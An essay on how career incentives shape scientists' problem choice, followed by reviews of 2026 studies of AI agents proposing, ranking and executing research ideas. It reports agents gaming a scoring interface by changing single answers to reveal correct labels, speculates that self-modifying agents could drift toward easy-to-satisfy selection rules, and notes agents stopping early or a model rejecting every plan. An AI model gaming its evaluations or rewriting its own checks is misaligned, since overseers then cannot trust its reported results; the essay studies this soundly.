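Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often biomedical scientists take risks. They used 6.5 million abstracts that the US National Library of Medicine had labelled with the chemicals they discuss, and counted a link whenever two chemicals appeared in the same abstract. A paper can repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals, or bring in a chemical that nobody has studied, which they call a jump. Repeated and new links can each stay inside a cluster of related chemicals or bridge two clusters, which makes five strategies in all.

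The table leaves out the difference between clusters and bridges. The second column counts links from 1983 to 2008. The third counts papers up to 2002, classed by whether they contain a jump, a new link or neither.

| Strategy | Share of links | Average citations per paper | Success rate needed to match repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | |
| New link between known chemicals | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% of the rate for repeating |
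| Jump to a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% of the rate for repeating |

The last column divides the citations for repeating by those for the riskier strategy. If 90% of repeat projects end in a paper, a jump has to succeed about 58% of the time to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues doubt that jumps succeed that often, so a scientist who only wants citations should repeat. Their doubt is a judgment, because failed projects leave no abstracts from which to measure the success rate.

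The shares barely changed in 25 years, even though the ratio of possible new links to known ones grew from 22 to 188. Most of the untested links were probably not worth testing, but scientists still don't seem to have responded much to the growing number of opportunities.

Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals and new links more often than other scientists. Foster and colleagues think the hope of such recognition explains why scientists gamble as often as they do. But so few scientists win prizes, and so late in their careers, that they can hardly learn from prizes which gambles to take.

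Scientists who change subject are also less likely to write a highly cited paper. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared the journals that each new paper cited with those its author had cited before, and counted a paper with an entirely different set as the largest possible pivot. The data covered 26 million papers and 1.7 million American patents, according to Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*. Papers did worse the further scientists moved from their earlier work. Just over 7% of the closest papers were among the most-cited 5%, compared with about 2% of the furthest. The same pattern held for scientists who moved into COVID-19 research, which is useful evidence because the pandemic gave them a reason to move that was unrelated to how their old projects were going.

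Hill and colleagues attribute most of the penalty to how hard it is to learn a new field. The penalty is as large for young scientists as for established ones, so a lost reputation can't be the main cause, and papers that follow a large pivot engage less with established knowledge. If they are right, the penalty is partly accurate feedback about feasibility, which Alon says depends on who is doing the work. It is weaker evidence that the scientist should have stayed in the old field. Someone whose old subject is exhausted needs to know how the new paper compares with the next one they would have written there, which may have been worse than any of their earlier papers. A published review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), also objects that the research underexplores the benefits of pivoting and that the timing of rewards could explain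 part of the result.

The penalty for changing discipline begins at doctoral admissions. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a doctorate outside their own discipline are less likely to get in. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. The outsiders who were admitted were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. This suggests that admissions committees were not merely prejudiced, because if they were, we would expect the outsiders they admitted to be unusually strong.

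### Narrowly missing a grant

To find out whether people learn anything from a setback, researchers need to compare people who were equally good before it. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists who applied for NIH research grants between 1990 and 2005 and whose scores either fell just short of the funding line or just cleared it. Review panels can barely distinguish between two good applications, so chance must have decided many of these cases, and the two groups looked alike on everything the study measured from before the decision. Those who cleared the line received grants averaging $1.3 million over five years.

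The near miss gave an applicant roughly a one-in-eight chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years. But those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and more of their papers were hits, meaning that they ranked in the most-cited 5% for their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The gap was similar over the next five years.

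The near-miss group may have done better because its weaker scientists had left. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until both groups had lost the same share of people, which raises the remaining winners' hit rate as far as possible. A rough calculation shows why such departures might not explain the gap. If one winner in nine had no hits and an average number of papers, removing those people would raise the winners' hit rate from 13.3% to about 15%. The actual test was harsher than that, and the near-miss group still had the higher hit rate.

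Some scientists therefore seem to have left, and others seem to have improved. In a separate analysis based only on whether a score fell above or below the funding line, a near miss raised citations per paper by an estimated 34%, but the result is only just statistically significant.

It is less clear what the survivors learned. Wang and colleagues checked whether they did more novel work, found better collaborators, changed their research direction or moved to another institution. None of these explained the improvement, even in combination. The only hint of a difference was that survivors tended to publish on fashionable topics, but controlling for this did not shrink the gap. They may have worked harder or chosen better questions within the same topics, which these measures would not detect. In any case, a near miss is little evidence against a problem, since narrow losers score almost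 the same as narrow winners. Yin and colleagues likewise found that among people who failed repeatedly, only some improved.

### When failure costs less

After career pressure eases, scientists should go on choosing much the same problems if their careers mostly taught them judgment, but start taking more risks if their careers mostly enforced caution.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, funds biologists in a way that tolerates early failure. It supports people rather than projects, usually for five years at a time with at least one renewal, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding. For a renewal, scientists submit only their five best papers. In practice, the first review was lenient. It ended about 16% of appointments, and scientists' recent achievements did not predict which ones. The second review ended 28%, and achievements did predict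 the outcome. NIH grants of the period lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and were hard to renew without results.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH. They dropped people with no good counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists. They estimate that an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. By their estimate, it also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The keywords on the HHMI scientists' papers also changed more than those on the prizewinners' papers.

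The flops are the most telling result, because if HHMI had only picked future stars, there is no obvious reason for them to have started failing more often. But Azoulay and colleagues can't rule out that the selectors recognised scientists who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI also pays generously, and its scientists published no more papers per dollar than those NIH funded. The two groups' output did not diverge until four or five years after the appointment, so a funder that reviewed these scientists after three years would have seen no advantage.

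Tenure, a permanent university post, removes a different threat. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. Publication rates rose steeply until about the year before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory fields and fell in others, such as mathematics and sociology. After tenure, about two thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic and about one third abandoned an old one, but almost nobody changed direction completely. More of their papers combined earlier work in unusual ways than before, and fewer were highly cited.

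This looks like the HHMI pattern of more risk, but without the extra successes. The fall in hits may be partly an illusion, because a recent hit helps a candidate get tenure, and hits would then seem to become rarer even if the person had not changed. The rise in novelty is harder to explain that way, but it was gradual, with no sharp break at tenure, and scientists may become more adventurous with age. Tripodi and colleagues also found that papers on new topics did better than later papers on old ones. Some academics had evidently stayed with a topic too long, perhaps partly because they needed to look productive before tenure.

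Longer grants alone don't seem to free researchers to take risks. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American academics hypothetical grants of random size and length and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and only slightly. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports a similar divide between established and junior authors. Between 2022 and 2025 the average size of established authors' pivots grew from 0.223 to 0.256, while that of junior authors stayed about the same. If language models are making it easier to change subject, junior authors, who have the most to lose, aren't taking advantage of it.

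### Why scientists reward caution

Scientists largely set these rewards themselves, through hiring committees, review panels and prizes, yet many complain that research is too timid. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use a mathematical model to explain why scientists don't change the rewards.

In the model, a scientist chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. Colleagues see only the result, so when a project produces nothing, they can't tell whether the scientist took a risk that failed or did no work. To get anyone to work, the community has to reward a publishable result more than no result, and this discourages risk.

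In their simplest example, a project with risk r fails with probability r even if the scientist works flat out. If it succeeds, its average value is also r, so riskier successes are worth more. With full effort, the expected value is

s = r(1 − r)

which is highest at r = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. The community could get scientists to take that much risk by paying lavishly for major discoveries and little for anything else, but many would then end up with nothing through bad luck. The reward scheme that scientists like best spreads the money more evenly and yields about 0.203, or 19% less science.

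The conflict disappears if effort is visible, because the community can then pay the same amount to everyone who works, whatever they find, and nobody has a reason to avoid risk. Scientists could in principle record their hours as lawyers do, but Bergstrom told Musser, "I don't want anybody looking over my shoulder and counting face time".

The model assumes that all scientists are equally able and that each attempts one project. Real scientists can hedge by running a safe project beside a risky one. Desperation can also reverse the effect. Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play it safe until one explained that the odds of getting an academic job were now so poor that gambling made sense.

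### Credit and the division of labour

Careers might improve a field's choice of problems even if no scientist's judgment gets better. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). A field usually does best if its members try several approaches, but if each picks the most promising one, they all pick the same one. Scientists who want credit have a reason to spread out, because a less promising approach that few people are trying may give each of them a better chance of being the one who succeeds.

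Suppose twenty scientists are looking for the structure of a molecule and only one of two approaches can work. An approach taken by n scientists succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 10) if it is the better one and 0.36n/(n + 10) if it is the other.

If all twenty scientists work on the better approach, the field has a 40% chance of success and each scientist has a 2% chance of the credit. The first to switch to the other approach would have a 3.3% chance of the credit, so someone who cares about credit will switch, and others will follow. They stop when fifteen people are on the better approach and five on the other, because each then has a 2.4% chance of the credit and anyone who moved would lower their own. The field's chance of success has risen to 48%, while the best possible split, thirteen and seven, would give just under 49%. The scientists had to know roughly how good each approach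 was and how many people were working on it, but they didn't have to care about the field or become wiser.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving credit only to whoever makes a discovery first, because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. A scientist who expects no reward for coming second has to consider, before choosing a project, whether others are likely to finish it first.

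Real races penalize losers less than Strevens's argument assumes. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists racing to determine protein structures. The losers were nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). A runner-up who keeps most of the citations therefore has less reason to leave a crowded problem.

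Racing also lowers the quality of the work, and it is more common on the problems scientists consider important. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the top-ranked structures more than two months sooner, and these structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on objective measures of quality.

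The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit many different structures and who seldom published them in journals. This suggests that the link doesn't exist only because important proteins are harder to solve. Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

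In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated scientists whom nobody directs and found that they do not divide their efforts efficiently. Testing an unpopular idea puts the scientist who does it at a disadvantage, while everyone who hears the result benefits, so each would rather someone else did the testing. This differs from Kitcher's example, in which whoever succeeds with the unpopular approach gets all the credit.

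Caution may even spread without anyone choosing it. *The natural selection of conservative science* (2019) treats research groups as a population in which successful groups train the people who found new ones. The head of a conservative group can teach students to continue its successful projects. Success on a risky project is much harder to repeat, so a group that took the risk may leave no successors who work the same way. Selection then favours safe research, even though the risk-taking group did better in its own time.

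### Selecting among versions of an agent

Some developers improve agents by a similar selection process. The idea comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

The system begins with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks some agents from the archive as parents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Each parent studies records of the tasks it failed and proposes a change to its own code. The system tests the resulting child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive only if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, had risen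 from 20% to 50%.

| | A scientific career | The Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What selection acts on | A person | A version of an agent's code |
| How it measures success | Papers, citations, grants and colleagues' opinions | The share of set programming tasks solved |
| What follows a poor result | Less money, and perhaps leaving research | Fewer descendants, or deletion if the agent no longer works |
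| What carries over | What the scientist remembers and teaches | Code that descendants inherit, and a record of the parent's failures |

Keeping weak agents in the archive is a little like HHMI's lenient first review, since a change that lowers the score today may prove useful several generations later. Inheritance also works better than it does among scientists, because a child agent gets an exact copy of its parent's code, while a student may fail to pick up what made a bold project succeed.

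The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), goes further by guiding its search with a measure that covers a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. Universities would do something similar if they judged professors by how their students turned out. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has different versions share their experience, so a useful lesson isn't confined to one line of descent.

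None of this selects for skill at choosing problems, because people set the tasks. Letting the agents choose their own tasks wouldn't fix this if the system still selected them by the share they solved, because the agents that chose the easiest tasks would win.

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine also decide how its archive works and how it picks parents, and the system can't change these rules. Newer systems such as Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Scientists have some control over the rules used to judge them, and in Gross and Bergstrom's model they choose comfortable ones. An agent has no livelihood to protect, but if it learned to alter its own selection rules, it could still drift towards rules that are easy to satisfy.

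### Agents with no career to lose

An agent has no career to lose if a project fails, so it ought to be better suited than a young scientist to projects that probably will. Suppose a project takes three years and has a one-in-ten chance of a major discovery. A scientist who attempts five of them in a row has a 59% chance of making no major discovery in 15 years. A developer who gives twenty such projects to twenty agents has an 88% chance of at least one major discovery.

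The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently. Twenty copies of the same model may share a mistaken assumption, which could bring their combined chance much closer to one in ten. Human scientists differ in training, temperament and what they want credit for, and a developer would have to create that variety deliberately.

Lacking a career does not make an agent bold, either. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses first and ended with safe, narrow claims. They may have learned this caution from their training data. Language models learn about research largely from papers written by people with careers to protect. In biomedical chemistry, more than five out of six published links repeat a known one. A model trained to prefer what scientists usually do or cite can learn their caution even though their reasons for it don't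 apply to the model.

Agents have one advantage over Gross and Bergstrom's scientists because their effort is visible. A log records what an agent tried, how much computing time it used and when it stopped. A developer can therefore tell a bold project that failed from one that the agent barely attempted, and can reward the bold attempt. In the shadow evaluations, for example, a developer could have used a log to identify the agent that stopped early with money left. But judgment is harder to assess from a log than effort, because an agent that spends days on a hopeless problem looks as diligent as one that spends them on a good problem and is unlucky.

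To tell those two apart, the agent would have to record before each project why the problem matters, how likely it thinks success is, and what result would make it stop. If about one in ten of the projects it gives a one-in-ten chance succeed, a run of failures is no evidence against the agent. If none of fifty such projects succeeds, its forecasts are probably too optimistic, because accurate forecasts would lead to fifty straight failures only about once in 200 sets of fifty. A scientist would need more than a lifetime to attempt fifty three-year projects.

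The agent also needs a reason to stop a failing project. A scientist loses years to one and can't get them back, while an agent has no such loss and the developer pays for the computing. HHMI's arrangement could be adapted. The developer would give the agent a fixed budget for many projects, overlook the early failures, and later judge it on its few best results. But if the developer only deletes the agents that did badly, the rest will have learned nothing from those agents' choices. The developer would have to train the next agent on records of the failed projects, and someone would have to decide which of those failures were mistakes.

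## What agents choose when the choice is theirs

To test how well an agent chooses, researchers have to give it a real choice and find something to compare its choice with. Several studies in 2026, almost all in machine learning, compared agents' choices with what a field went on to publish, what experienced researchers preferred, and the results of the experiments.

### What agents propose

Zhong and colleagues had agents search the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with the papers people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

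A language model summarised each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each 2026 paper, the system found the five most similar proposals, and a second model checked, for each part, whether any of them shared it with the paper. Parts that papers rarely share counted for more. Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way to show how much the work of researchers in one field normally overlaps.

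The agents' ideas overlapped little with what researchers proposed. A paper's measured overlap with the ideas in the most similar other papers was about 12%. The agents reached about 18% of that human level, so they anticipated roughly 2% of what researchers proposed. They came closer in what they read, with citation overlap at about 26% of the human level.

Human authors had one advantage, since a paper from August 2026 can respond to a result from March that isn't in the frozen literature. But this can't be the whole explanation, because four of the six models may have seen 2026 papers in training, and they matched fewer ideas than the two older models, which could not have seen them.

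More seriously, a high matching score doesn't mean a model has good ideas. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Its proposals may have been vague enough to overlap with many papers. Most of the models were also small or cheap, so we can infer little about the strongest ones from these results.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the directions a field is working on but rarely propose the approaches its researchers take. In one example, people and agents both tried to speed up a type of language model that is slow because it keeps fetching parts of itself from memory. The human researchers retrained the component that selects which parts to use so that it would reuse recent ones. One agent instead proposed keeping the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next.

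However, the agents that covered a field's directions well had been given a topic to start from. The table shows what happened in automated research when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as people wrote papers.

| Who chose | Different tasks | Different methods | Different pairings of task and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents told only the research area | 36 | 103 | 710 |
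| Agents given a topic and shown other agents' proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

When the agents chose for themselves, they worked on fewer than a fifth as many tasks as the researchers did. They matched only 2% of the papers' problems, while the papers matched 19% of one another's. This model was even further behind on approaches, but the table suggests that it is also weak at choosing problems, and that the researchers' list of topics partly hid this weakness.

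Kanke gave agents a narrower choice and stronger models. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments that might show whether a new direction was worth a larger study. It did this once as a single researcher and once as a team with two proposers, a critic and a leader. One run failed, which left 415 experiments. Separate agents then tried to carry out each one within 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

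Other models judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new, a good result for agents that cost about $15 to $24 per set of five, including running the experiments. But "new" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet, which is likely when the original paper is only a few weeks old. To find out which experiments were obvious, Kanke asked all six models to list ten follow-ups after reading only the paper. These lists included 44% of the proposed experiments. Of the 194 experiments judged sound, valuable and new, 73 went beyond the original paper and seemed non-obvious to the model reviewers.

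About two thirds of the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. One paper's appendix argued that a faster way of generating text was correct. The four larger models wrote the same experiment first in all eight of their runs on that paper, a check of the appendix's argument.

The models differed a good deal, though. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed experiments that stayed closer to the paper, and the reviewers more often recommended a larger study for these.

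Nobody gave human researchers the same papers and instructions, so 44% might be normal. People also stay close to earlier work, and asking for a cheap experiment inspired by a paper encourages obvious answers. Models also supplied all the ratings. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers weigh novelty less than experts do, so they may be poor judges of which experiments are original.

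### Overlooked ideas or weaker ones

A proposal that matches no published paper could still be a good idea that the field has overlooked. Zhong and colleagues tested this by giving 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 to eleven experienced reviewers who didn't know which were which. Half of the documents came from pairs in which a proposal and a paper shared an idea, and the rest had no counterpart. The table shows how far the proposals scored below the papers in each of these two groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

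| What reviewers rated | Gap where ideas matched | Gap where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Soundness | 9.4 | 13.2 |
| Feasibility | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Expected success | 14.8 | 25.8 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were the least likely to succeed, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. This is probably right for most of them. But the gap in overall quality was the same in both halves, so the conclusion depends on the reviewers' forecasts of what would work.

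Those forecasts may be biased against the proposals. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so they often knew what they were reading and may have marked the proposals down. The papers also had an advantage on expected success, because researchers seldom publish a plan that failed. And if reviewers are too hard on very novel proposals, as the experiment at an American medical school suggested, they would underrate the few good ideas among the unmatched ones.

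Carrying the ideas out is a better test. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, as more novel than ideas from human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from that study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

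| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

On every measure, the AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas but ended up scoring lower. Their scores fell significantly more, but with only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but it doesn't show that they were worse.

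The researchers could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the central method. Someone working freely would often change a failing method, so the study may understate the potential of both kinds of idea.

Its most important result may be that the scores ideas received before and after someone tried them were only weakly related. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterward. So experienced researchers couldn't reliably tell from a description which projects would turn out well. This limits any test that uses their opinion of a proposal as the correct answer.

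### Choosing among ideas

An agent that produces many mediocre ideas could still do good research if it could recognise the best ones. Kanke's agents ranked their five experiments and gave each a probability of passing a threshold they had set in advance. Because every experiment was run regardless of rank, Kanke could compare the agents' choices with the alternatives, which human scientists almost never get to do.

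In 38% of cases, the agents' first choice was the experiment that the auditing models valued most. A random pick would have matched the models' top choice in 20%. Always taking the experiment that the agent wrote first would have done almost as well as the agent's own choice, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). In nearly half of the runs, the agent's first choice was the one it had written first.

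This habit favours obvious ideas. The experiment an agent wrote first was on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth. First choices also passed their thresholds more often than last choices (47% against 29%). A cautious student might also start with the experiment that seems most likely to work.

Kanke measured the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, while always forecasting the average pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well, so searching the literature and reading the code did not measurably improve the agents' forecasts.

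Two features of the setup limit what this shows. The descriptions had to be complete enough for another agent to run the experiment, so they may have contained most of what the first agent knew. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless of how they ranked them. An agent with a limited budget might think harder about its ranking.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with people about which proposals are better. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one of the two. Claude Fable 5 agreed with that preference 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

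Fable 5's 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score five points above or below 50%. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently, the luckiest would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. The other 18 models all scored within the range that chance would explain.

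The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by keeping only confident judgments made after discussion, and then only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The test therefore leaves out close decisions, where good taste would be most useful. Researchers disagreed most often because they had different expectations about what would work or weighed importance against feasibility differently. More evidence could settle the first kind of disagreement but not necessarily the second.

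Some of the models' mistakes arose because they tended to choose the proposal that answered its question more directly. Each proposal addressed a question such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack, but the researchers and the models had the same instructions not to worry much about how closely it did so. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points on the pairs it affected, though there were only 18. A model trained to follow instructions may have trouble choosing the best proposal when that proposal answers a different question.

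A small trial in December 2025 shows how much human selection can add. Baig and colleagues had a model write 40 proposals, picked the best two themselves, and entered them in a real selection round for a research fellowship without saying where they came from. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, but Baig and colleagues had already discarded the other 38.

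Before judging whether a project is important, an agent could at least reject plans that cannot answer their research question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 plans taken from papers submitted to ICLR, with the results removed, and labelled each plan sound or unsound according to the original reviewers' scores. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92% of the sound plans and 74% of the unsound ones.

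Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. Suppose an agent has written 100 plans, 20 of them sound. Based on the average results for the 12 models, the two prompts would have these effects.

| Prompt | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Share of approved plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 of 20 | 59 of 80 | 24% |
| Strict | 7 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 31% |

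The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more plans, both sound and unsound. GPT-5.4, which had been the best at telling sound plans from unsound ones, rejected every plan. Losing two thirds of the sound plans might be acceptable for an agent that can write new ones easily, but more than two thirds of the plans it approved would still be unsound.

The original reviewers had seen the full papers, so some of them may have marked a plan down because of disappointing results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Judging whether a plan is sound is also only part of choosing a problem well.

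### When people choose the problem

These results look odd next to what agents achieve on problems people chose for them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. Success had a clear measure, a score on which 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

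Two of the researchers had spent seven days adapting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves, and several of their ideas worked in directions the researchers had expected to fail. The agents had an advantage because they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

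Some of the success was specific to the test. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this in several ways. For example, they changed the answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. The best method worked on new datasets in mathematics and programming, but a second one failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the leading methods on a larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

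People had also made some of the choices that agents in the other studies found difficult. They picked the problem, designed the score and gave each agent a different starting direction. When nine agents started without directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. DeepSeek's agents had narrowed their choices in a similar way when told only the research area.

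Agents need more than a well-chosen problem to do good research. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had questions from human researchers, but they still wrote poor papers. They had no score they could use to judge an idea within hours. In TasteVal, agents had such a score and needed less computing time than human experts did.

Wen and colleagues suggest that agents that try enough different directions may not need taste, if taste only means picking directions that turn out well. This is reasonable when trying an idea costs a few dollars and a computer can score the result. With nine agents, a bad direction uses up one ninth of the effort, and the other agents carry on. The suggestion is much less convincing when each idea takes a researcher 100 hours, as in Si and colleagues' study, or seven months, as in Greider's search for telomerase. Variety also can't help anyone choose the score,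 since an agent needs a score before it can tell which attempt did best.

### What laboratories delegate

AI companies delegate work to agents roughly as these tests would suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. It also described large gaps in Claude's judgment when choosing goals. People were still better at picking important problems, judging whether to trust a result and recognising a dead end.

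Anthropic tested a smaller kind of choice, using records of its researchers working with Claude. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and showed various models only what had happened up to that point. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier.

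These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model would win roughly 42% overall. The improvement over five months is more informative than either figure, although a judge given the session's outcome may favour a suggestion that happens to fit it. Deciding what to try next when a training run crashes is also very different from deciding what to study.

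Outside evidence supports this. Kanke notes that METR's risk assessment, which covered February and March 2026, found no sign that the laboratories it examined let agents set research agendas or budgets.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every day of their own. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, very little of it was high-level planning. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision about what to study takes far fewer words than the resulting code.

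OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that OpenAI still called humans "central to AI development".

These statements describe what companies do, and the companies' reasons may have little to do with what agents can do. A company might have people make the research decisions because it worries about losing control, or because its staff enjoy making them. It also has a reason to emphasise human control when the public is worried about AI that improves itself. Anthropic expects that research taste may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. It adds that progress would speed up even if models never acquired it, because each person would be directing much more work.

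### Finding the cause

Most of these studies compare finished models with people or with one another, so they can't show why agents choose as they do. An agent that prefers obvious experiments would get the same scores whether it does so because nobody corrected its choices during training, because it learned from papers by cautious scientists, or because its training rewarded answers that people find agreeable.

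A few of the studies changed what an agent received, and their results give some hints. Zhong and colleagues let agents read one another's proposals, somewhat as members of a research community do. The proposals became more varied but hardly any closer to what people went on to study. Kanke's teams included a critic, whose comments led to stricter tests but had little effect on the kinds of question the teams asked.

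Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, which is a little like having a mentor. This helped only some of the models. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A student who relied on such shortcuts would learn to please a supervisor without learning how to choose problems.

All three changes gave an already trained model extra information for one task. Scientists receive corrections over years, and these change how they make later choices, so a fair comparison would have to change the model's training. Tong and colleagues came closer by comparing training with and without the citation judge, but nobody carried out the resulting ideas.

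A more direct experiment would begin with four copies of one model. One would train on mentors' comments on its proposals, another on the results of experiments it had chosen, and a third on citations. The fourth would train for as long on something unrelated to choosing problems. All four would then choose projects using the same fixed set of papers. If only the second copy improved, that would be good evidence that what agents had mainly lacked was experience with projects of their own.

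The difficult part would be scoring the choices. Scoring them by citations or by mentors' opinions would unfairly favor the copy trained on that measure. Carrying out the projects would be fairer, but Si and colleagues found that about 20 ideas of each kind were too few to separate AI ideas from human ones. With 100 ideas from each copy and 100 hours for each idea, the experiment would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Agents would have to do most of the work, as they did in Kanke's study, which would limit the test to projects they can already carry out well.
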